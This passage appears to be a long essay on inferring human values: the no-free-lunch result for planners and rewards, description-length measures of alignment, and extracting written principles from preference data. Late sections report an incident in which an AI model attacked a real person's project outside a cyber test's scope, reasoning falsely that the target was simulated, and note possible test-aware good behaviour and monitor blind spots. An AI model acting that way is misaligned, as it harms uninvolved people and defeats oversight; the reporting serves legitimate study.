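| Rational | Cake +2, harm to health −1.5, plus approval for good intentions | Serve cake and praise her good intentions |
| Rational | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her routine exactly as it is |
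| Indifferent (returns her actual behaviour whatever the reward) | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational (picks the lowest score) | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Make her do anything except what she does now |
| Gives in to temptation, but picks the lowest total | Cake −2, harm to health +5 | Ruin her health, preferably without cake |

Some of these pairs only restate the policy in another form. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. They include the pair with the indifferent planner and the two pairs whose rewards refer to "whatever she actually does". The indifferent planner would produce the same behaviour with any other reward. The last pair in the table reverses both the planner and the reward of the first, and it makes the same predictions because the two reversals cancel out.

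### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them. But they are nearly as short as any pair that fits. A program can turn any such pair into the policy by running the planner on the reward. If this instruction takes $a$ bits, then

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + a.$$

A program can also turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, written $p_\pi$, it only has to add "return this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. If that takes $b$ bits, then

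$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p, R) + a + b.$$

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest. The rational planner needs a loop that tries each action and keeps the one with the highest score, and its reward needs an instruction that compares each action with the policy's choice. The anti-rational version adds two minus signs. Suppose Dana's policy took 10,000 bits and these instructions took 200. The degenerate pairs would then take at most 10,200 bits, and no pair that fits could be much shorter than 10,000 bits.

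The argument also works for conditional complexity, because a machine with a trained model can carry out the same two steps. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, since the indifferent planner doesn't use the reward and runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be of similar length, as some people have suggested, doesn't help either, because one could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational planner with its made-up reward in the others.

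They also conjecture that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, is longer than the degenerate ones. One reason is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people would pay different amounts for goods after seeing the last digits of their own social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to include the size of every such effect. Another reason is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values, despite a very long search.

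This part of the case is weaker, because intricate biases lengthen the policy as well as the intended pair. If human brains contain something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the policy might run the planner on the reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, because each of them has to contain the policy. A better argument is that the intended pair also determines which of the person's actions are errors. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy unless a short program can derive the errors from the policy. Nobody knows whether such a program exists. The submitted version of the paper assumed that this extra information was large, and the NIPS reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and unjustified. The reply persuaded the reviewer, but the published version presents the claim only as a conjecture.

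The reviewer also complained that the constant might be large. The size matters because each additional bit halves a pair's probability under a standard simplicity prior. If the intended pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would start out about a million times as likely as each of them. But changing the programming language could easily reverse a margin of 20 bits. Simplicity might therefore favour the intended pair in some languages, but we could choose one of those languages for that reason only if we already knew which pair was intended.

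### Why more observations don't help

In ordinary induction, two rules that agree on all the cases so far usually disagree about some future case, and more data eventually shows which is right. The pairs in Dana's table agree about every possible case. For two such pairs, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{pair 1} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{pair 2} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{pair 1})}{P(\text{pair 2})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{pair 1})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{pair 2})},$$

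and the last fraction always equals 1. However long the machine watches, the odds stay where they started. Choosing between a pair and its mirror image takes a single bit, but no amount of behaviour supplies that bit.

Physics has theories that agree in this way too. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes one in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but an engineer could use either one to build the same bridge. With preferences the choice matters, because a machine will act on the reward it infers. A commenter on the essay imagines a machine that sees people drink coffee and avoid heroin. It might conclude that they would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. It could equally conclude that they want heroin, since people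 who try it go on to seek it, and avoid it by mistake.

Behaviour leaves some ambiguity about a person's rewards even when we know the person is rational, but this ambiguity is milder. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the behaviour of a nearly optimal expert determines the reward only up to a potential, which is an amount added when the person enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it. Watching the same expert in several different environments can reduce this ambiguity, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the degenerate pairs fit the person's behaviour in every environment.

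None of this prevents a machine from predicting what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect prediction from the start, and the Occam bound still applies to a machine that learns to predict human verdicts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that imitation learning, which copies a person's decision rule from examples, doesn't need to assume that the person acts optimally. Economists still infer preferences so that they can judge whether a policy makes people better off, or predict the effects of a policy with no close precedent. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show directly what a lower one would do. Economists assumed that car buyers act rationally on their preferences, which let them estimate what buyers wanted and calculate that a lower tax on new cars and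 a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't derive from observation. They suggest that a few modest assumptions might let it infer the rest from data.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much it helps to start from the assumption that an agent is rational. They simulated agents with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to infer each agent's planner and rewards together. When the network started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent, a second program pursuing the inferred rewards earned 86% of the available reward on average. Without that start, the second program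 earned 2.6%. Yet when the walls were moved, the network without that start predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the network with it. The grids were simple and the agents artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can predict behaviour better while learning almost nothing about what the agent wants.

Recent theoretical work relaxes similar assumptions without removing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect people. For each person, someone declares a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps only the rewards that respect every limit. Adding people can narrow the set considerably, even if none of them is close to optimal. However, the result depends heavily on the declared limits. If they are too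 tight, the method may discard the true reward, and if they are as loose as possible, it discards nothing. A reward that gives every action the same score always survives, because no behaviour can fall short of it, so the method needs an additional rule to avoid selecting it.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn at most which option is best. Learning how much better one option is than another requires a stronger assumption, such as that the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula with an adjustable sensitivity to reward. If someone settles into choosing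 thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, thrillers are worth one point more to them if their sensitivity is 1, but only half a point more if it is 2.

An assumption that is roughly right may still be useful. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so they work out which errors in the model lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of human bias caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model caused smaller ones.

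### Asking people what they want

Dana says that she wants to diet, but the machine can't use this statement alone to choose between the pairs in the table, because the statement is part of her policy and every pair predicts it. To believe her, the machine must assume that her planner works properly when she speaks in the morning and fails when she eats in the afternoon. That may well be true of Dana. A similar assumption is harder to make about people who praise a charity and never donate to it, because their words may be less reliable than their actions.

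The same problem affects the comparisons used to train preference models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the log-odds that a person picks one answer over another as

$$\eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the answer is on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the more confident answer. If people pick an answer 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. The answer might be slightly better ($\Delta = 0.4$, $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 0$), or much better in a way that people hardly notice ($\Delta = 4$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0$). It might also be worse but more confident ($\Delta = -1$, $\beta = 1$, $\eta = 1.4$). Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, however many there are and whatever model the developer fits to them.

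Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is easier to notice when C is compared with B. The majority is right about every pair. But a standard preference model trained equally on all three comparisons ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's.

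Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, so it adds information that the choices don't contain. To use response times to learn values, a developer has to assume that hesitation means the same thing for values as it did for the bars, where the experimenter knew the right answer. Response times are also behaviour, so an indifferent planner could reproduce them.

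### Known errors, and looking inside the brain

Psychologists already know a good deal about human error, and a machine could use their findings to correct for it. They often study an error by giving people a task with a clear goal, such as earning as much money as possible, and observing how they fall short. Shah and colleagues did something similar by giving the network the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, so it could learn the agent's planner and then infer the remaining rewards. A program pursuing the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, even though the method didn't start from a rational planner. The known rewards added information, but the method still had to assume that the agent plans the same way in both sets of tasks. That is a strong assumption for people, since someone may be impulsive about food but patient about money.

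Applying such knowledge to human feedback also requires someone to decide which judgements are mistaken. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that adjusts its assumption about how rational a person is when it detects signs of bias. The method improved the learned reward even when it detected bias imperfectly. But the paper warns that letting a language model overrule people's explicit preferences could be paternalistic.

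Better prediction of behaviour can't establish which judgements are mistaken. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on language models that were intended to have particular preferences. A model of their behaviour predicted new choices better when it could depart from those preferences, even after the researchers allowed for imperfect decisions. The language models may have acquired different preferences, or the fitted preferences may reflect errors that the researchers' account of decision-making left out.

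The proof treats planners and rewards only as functions with inputs and outputs, so it does not cover evidence from inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. Someone who could read the steps in her reasoning could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each step referred to. A variable's name may show this in a computer program, but in a brain someone has to work out which activity represents winning and which represents Bob, and that interpretation may reintroduce some of the assumptions that the evidence was meant to replace.

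### Priors from human language

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often match. Since the no-free-lunch result applies to humans too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want, so a language model could learn to make them. Given Dana's story, it would probably output that she gives in to temptation.

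This is the most promising reply because it supplies a detailed prior that nobody has to write by hand. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that a standard preference model treats every difference between two answers as an equally plausible reason for a choice, and that developers have no clear way to specify otherwise through a network's parameters. If a system could express its guesses in ordinary language, Dana could read and correct them.

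A language model's prior gives more probability to "she wants to be healthy but can't resist cake" than to "she wants to do exactly what she does" because people give explanations of the first kind far more often. The second is just as short in English. The model's training text is evidence about how people attribute motives, and a developer who relies on it assumes that those attributions are mostly correct. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong argues that people attribute preferences in this sense to satisfy them, not to predict behaviour better. If so, success at prediction can't show that the attributions are right. A machine with this prior would probably serve Dana far better than one that had settled on a degenerate pair. But if most writers were wrong about why people like her eat cake, nothing she did would correct the machine's mistake.

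## How much a pretrained language model shortens the description

The language model that guesses why Dana eats cake has learned more from its training text than how people explain each other's motives. The same text taught it what cake, health and good intentions are. Developers who collect human judgements today nearly always use them to train a model of this kind, so the length that matters is the number of bits the model still lacks. If $f$ is the function that returns people's verdicts and $\theta$ is the trained model, then

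$$K(f) \le K(\theta) + K(f \mid \theta) + c.$$

A description from scratch can start with the whole model, whose length is the first term on the right. A learner that already has the model needs examples only for the second term. Developers have already covered the first term by training the model on ordinary text. Olmo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, learned from about 23.7 terabytes of such text before anyone adapted it to a particular task.

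### Counting the bits for real tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured conditional lengths to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. "Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task such as following instructions, so the hypothesis could be true of a model that follows harmful instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. Other supporters noted that people can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many parameters as it has, or by writing a careful prompt. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples.

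Examples, parameters and prompts are hard to compare, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues converted them all into bits. In their framework, a task consists of a set of inputs with a probability for each, a set of outputs, and a function that scores the output for each input. The task's complexity given the model, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches an average score of $\delta$ with the model's help. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a short program only if the program can use a pretrained model.

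Earlier researchers had measured knowledge by the bits it saves. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), counted the bits needed to send the labels of a language task to someone who already has a model's internal representations of the inputs. Perez, Kiela and Cho, in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, called a capability useful for some data if the shortest program that uses it is shorter than the shortest program that doesn't. Task complexity, by contrast, counts the length of everything needed to adapt the model, including the code.

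Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs in several ways. The simplest programs precede each question with a prompt that contains a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. These programs can store the prompt compactly because they use the model to decode it, and text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. Other programs store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering questions. They decode each batch with the model and then train the model on that batch, much as Bob does with Alice's prequential code. The longest programs store an adapter, a set of extra weights that the researchers had trained for the task.

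The same change to a model can have very different lengths depending on how it is described. Other researchers had compressed the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights to about one bit per parameter, or about three billion bits for SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters. The largest dataset in the experiments takes only about 30 million bits, and a program can recreate the changes by training the model on it again.

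As with Kolmogorov complexity, the measured lengths are only upper bounds, because a shorter program might exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained weights, but this didn't work. They couldn't tell whether the programs were already close to the minimum length or the method was a poor one.

The researchers count Python's libraries as part of the machine, so the program's length excludes the code that runs a language model. It also excludes the work of finding the program. They trained the adapters for school mathematics on 395,000 worked problems, but counted only the finished adapter and a short script. A short program therefore doesn't show that a learner could have found it with few examples.

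### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

On GSM8K, a test of school math problems, the pretrained models started with accuracies of 2.6% to 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. Much of this program may be routine code, since the shortest programs mostly used prompts and the script that handles a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took up about 82 bytes.

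Gaining another six percentage points, to reach 78.4%, took 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not do much better. For translation from English to French, a program of 499 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a scale that measures overlap with reference translations. Instruction-following took far more bits. The test measures whether models obey rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase or using no commas, and the pretrained models needed somewhat more than $10^7$ bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to do as well as they could.

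| Pretrained model | Task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% |

The last three rows give the best scores the researchers reached with those models. When they started from Olmo3-7B's architecture with random weights, they reached at most 1.1% in mathematics and 26.6% in following instructions, so pretraining supplied most of the ability.

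Nobody knows how much shorter the model makes these descriptions, because we would need the length of the shortest program that isn't given the model. Such a program could include a copy of Olmo3-32B, which takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about 51 gigabytes after ordinary file compression, but the shortest program for school mathematics could be much smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore state the hypothesis entirely in terms of conditional lengths, which treat the model as given.

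Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made the programs much shorter. After post-training, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly improved the scores. SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8% in mathematics and 70.5% in following instructions. But the post-training data for both models included material from the training sets for these tests. A program may therefore be short because the model was recently trained on the task, so its length is weaker evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

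The lengths also fell for a more general reason. The program doesn't have to contain anything the model learned in post-training, which used about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3 and about 180 gigabytes for the Olmo3 models. Similarly, a model trained on a million human comparisons may need only a short prompt to predict the next one, because what it learned from them is already in $\theta$.

None of the tasks in these experiments involved judging what people value. Each also had a fixed scorer, whose length doesn't count towards the program's length. A computer can check whether a final number is correct or a text contains commas. With human values, the scorer is the function whose length is in dispute.

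A researcher could instead have a panel of people do the scoring, and look for the shortest program that agrees with them on 90% of a set of cases. If the cases are everyday ones and the program can use a current language model, it might well be under a kilobyte. Like the program that reads diary entries, it could still do very badly on unusual cases.

### Eliciting and teaching

Fine-tuning can bring out, or elicit, an ability that a model already has, or it can teach a new one. The two are hard to tell apart from scores alone, since a model that can't do something and a model that could do it with the right prompt may fail equally badly at first. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish them by the number of useful bits a model absorbs from its training data. They define excess description length as

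$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of bits that the $i$th label takes when the model encodes it before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits that a new label takes once training is over.

Alice used 520 bits to send Bob 1,000 verdicts. If her final model encodes new verdicts at 0.35 bits each, the excess description length is $520 - 350 = 170$ bits. The prequential regret was higher, at 220 bits, because the final model encoded its own training verdicts at 0.3 bits each. The excess description length does not count memorisation because it is measured on new labels, so random labels give a value of about zero on average, however long the training lasts. Yang and colleagues preferred the regret because it requires no separate test set.

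When a model already has an ability, very little information may be enough to bring it out. *Bits That Count* reports experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 20 to 200 bytes. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

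Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can teach a learner so much. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them gives "yes" for a particular case. If the answer is "yes", the learner knows the rule, and a single label has removed ten bits of uncertainty. But the learner would see "yes" only once in 1,024 times, so the label supplies about 0.01 bits on average. This is therefore consistent with the minimum of 8,000 comparisons for an 8,000-bit specification.

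A written demonstration can give more information than a yes-or-no label because it can take many forms. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "2 × 2" or with a remark that this is a simple addition problem. If the model can already produce all of these, one example is enough to show which kind of response the developer wants. Similarly, if pretraining had left only 16 plausible accounts of what people mean by "good", four yes-or-no labels on well-chosen cases where the accounts disagree could pick out the right one, provided it was among the 16.

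Such small numbers can be misleading because many tasks combine an ability with a format, and models learn the format quickly. A pretrained model might fail a mathematics problem partly because it continues the text without giving an answer, and a 545-byte program could correct that without improving its arithmetic. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself. The kind of training also doesn't show whether the behaviour is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

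A model could also appear to need only a few bytes to match human judgement while lacking facts that matter in rare cases, such as the 400 missing facts that together decide only one case in 10,000. This is because learning a rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of the cases improves the average by only $\pi\Delta$ bits per case.

### Does a short direction separate good from bad?

Research on emergent misalignment offers indirect evidence about which moral rules have short descriptions given a pretrained model. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a well-behaved chatbot on a narrow set of bad examples, such as computer code with security holes. The chatbot then often gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that the same can happen when developers train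 a model to stop refusing requests in one narrow domain.

A preference for short rules would explain this. The bad examples fit the general rule "behave badly", and they also fit the narrower rule "write insecure code but otherwise behave well". If the model already represents bad behaviour in general, describing the general rule takes only a reference to it, while describing the narrow rule also takes a restriction to insecure code. If that restriction took ten more bits, a standard simplicity prior would make the general rule 1,024 times as likely as the narrow one.

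In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain to find a version that had learned the narrow rule, meaning it fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They did not find one. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily reach the narrow rule. It is weaker evidence that the narrow rule is longer, because training can also miss a short rule, as the parity experiments of Shaw and colleagues showed.

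Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed this activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training and test questions. Both results suggest that fine-tuning uses a structure already in the model. But the misalignment was uneven across questions, which a single switch between good and bad would not explain.

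The model's competence also seems to matter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial tasks in which researchers trained a model to answer properly, then fine-tuned it on bad answers from one domain. The bad behaviour spread much further from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. Perhaps fine-tuning reverses a general habit of answering properly. If so, the relevant direction in the model might separate proper answers from improper ones, a distinction only loosely related to moral good and bad.

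*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the effect is as robust as it first appeared. In its experiments, narrow training did produce broad misalignment, and a small number of good examples at first seemed to remove it almost at once, which would fit the idea of a single switch very well. But the quick recovery depended largely on differences in response length. When the researchers removed those differences and kept the content the same, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

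These experiments make it plausible that many pretrained models contain a short reference to something like "bad behaviour", but they don't show that it closely matches human values. Insecure code and malicious advice are bad by almost any standard, so the experiments can't distinguish "what people condemn" from "what an assistant should refuse" or "what is wrong", which would classify some unfamiliar cases differently. Flipping a model from good to bad is like choosing between Dana's first pair and its mirror image, which takes a single bit however long the pair is.

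### Knowing values and acting on them

Yudkowsky's imaginary programmer had to explain to an AI why a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre is not an example of worthwhile happiness. Almost any current chatbot would raise that objection itself, since people have written about such cases for decades. Matthew Barnett argued in his 2023 LessWrong essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people worried about AI had expected it to be very hard to obtain a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does, and that language models had come close to providing one. Critics replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that their worry was that it would not be motivated to act accordingly.

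In terms of description length, both sides may be right. If a pretrained model can judge ordinary outcomes well, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small for that task, and a developer can write a short program that queries the model for a judgment. This is progress on writing down a goal. But the existence of a short program doesn't mean that training will make a model's actions depend on it. A short program could also call many other functions in the model, including one that predicts what a cruel person would do.

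An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on the difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the test gave it internet access, and it also tried to attack a software project run by a real person unconnected with the test. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with the company's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

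UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A model that can state the limits but doesn't reliably respect them would not meet this definition. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how far the model's judgements and actions diverged. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had relied on during the task and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the target and the rules.

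With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think its better behaviour may come partly from its awareness that it might be in an alignment test, so the behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

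The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often concluded that its target was part of the simulation, and often for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. This fits the hypothesis of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Anthropic found a similar pattern in separate incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

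These results favour the critics' view that knowing what is harmful doesn't guarantee acting on that knowledge, but they don't rule out that a model which knows human values can learn to follow them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model. As with Dana, behaviour alone doesn't settle what the model "wants", because a model that cares about people but misjudges whether they are real may act just like one that doesn't care.

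For measuring description length, answering questions about harm and avoiding harm during a long task are separate tasks, each with its own inputs and scorer. A short program for the first may not help at all with the second. A developer could try to connect them with a program that pauses the model before every action, asks it whether the action would harm a real person, and stops it if the answer is yes. The program might take only a few hundred bytes, and it would probably have stopped many of the attacks in the experiments with the most added evidence.

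It would have been much less reliable in the original incident, because Mythos 5 usually recognised the harm only after the researchers added evidence. A separate monitor may have the same weakness if it relies on the model's own account of the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in an earlier incident, because invalid reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable. Even a monitor with a perfect description of human values would approve an attack if it wrongly concluded that no real people would be affected.

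## Compressing recorded preferences into written principles

A developer writing a description of human values for a monitor can draw on comparisons that people have already made. If a page of principles could reproduce thousands of recorded choices, those choices would have a short description, at least for a reader able to apply the principles. In the two-part code, the principles are the rule, and the choices they don't reproduce are the exceptions. Researchers have been extracting such principles since 2024, and their results directly test how far recorded preferences can be compressed.

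### Working back from choices to a constitution

In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train another model on its choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They started with people's choices and looked for the constitution that best lets a language model reproduce them:

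$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\left(p_o, p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ is the original choices, $p_M(c)$ is the choices model $M$ makes when its prompt contains the constitution $c$, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the model's choice matches the original.

Nobody can search through every possible constitution, so the method works in five steps:

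1. A language model looks at each comparison and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings, since the model proposes many near-duplicates.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons and records whether it favours the answer the person chose, the other answer or neither.
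5. The method drops principles that are wrong more often than right and keeps the $n$ with the largest surplus of correct choices.

The last step also drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. This guards against principles that fit a few choices by luck, but it removes principles that matter only in rare cases, such as a requirement that the happy person be conscious.

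The method works when a short description exists. Findeis and colleagues created 30 comparisons based on three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, and the method's constitutions often came close to those rules.

Human choices are a harder test. The AlpacaEval dataset contains 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with most of these judgements without a constitution, and adding one slightly reduced its agreement. To leave room for improvement, the researchers reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. They extracted constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. Agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%. With 324 comparisons in each set, it rose from 34% to 61%.

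These results show that a short text can change a model's judgements on new cases, but a much shorter one would have done better. If GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels, an instruction to pick whichever answer it would normally reject should match about 73% of them, or 66% in the larger sample. Given the model, this instruction takes a single bit. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how well a model follows principles that go against its habits than of how far human preferences can be compressed.

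The savings are also small in bits. A label that a model predicts with 66% accuracy takes about 0.92 bits to encode, so the constitution saves 0.075 bits per comparison, or 49 bits over the whole dataset. At ten bits a word, five ten-word principles would take about 500 bits. Alice would use fewer bits by sending the labels one by one unless she had more than 6,000 of them.

### Sixty criteria from seventy comparisons

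Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted a longer text called a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers. For each comparison, a language model writes criteria and checks whether they lead it to the answer the person chose. If they don't, it rewrites them, up to ten times. The method then selects a compact core set from all the criteria collected so far.

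To do this, it represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and favours criteria whose embeddings point in different directions. It measures the variety of a set $R$ by its coding rate:

$$C = \tfrac12 \log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\, E^\top E\right),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. With embeddings of length one and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, and then adding a copy of either one lowers it to 1.07. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the rate most, until the gain becomes negligible.

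The procedure stopped after 70 comparisons, having produced about 60 criteria. A model then grouped these under five headings, including factual accuracy, clarity and compliance with the request. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that the rest of the data mostly repeats them.

The stopping point is weak evidence for this. The coding rate depends only on how varied the criteria are, not on how well they predict human choices. It also has a ceiling, and even if 60 criteria were completely unrelated, the sixtieth would raise the rate by only about 0.001. In the experiment the gain did turn negative, which can't happen with unrelated criteria, so the model had started to repeat itself. But it may have done so before finding all the patterns in the choices.

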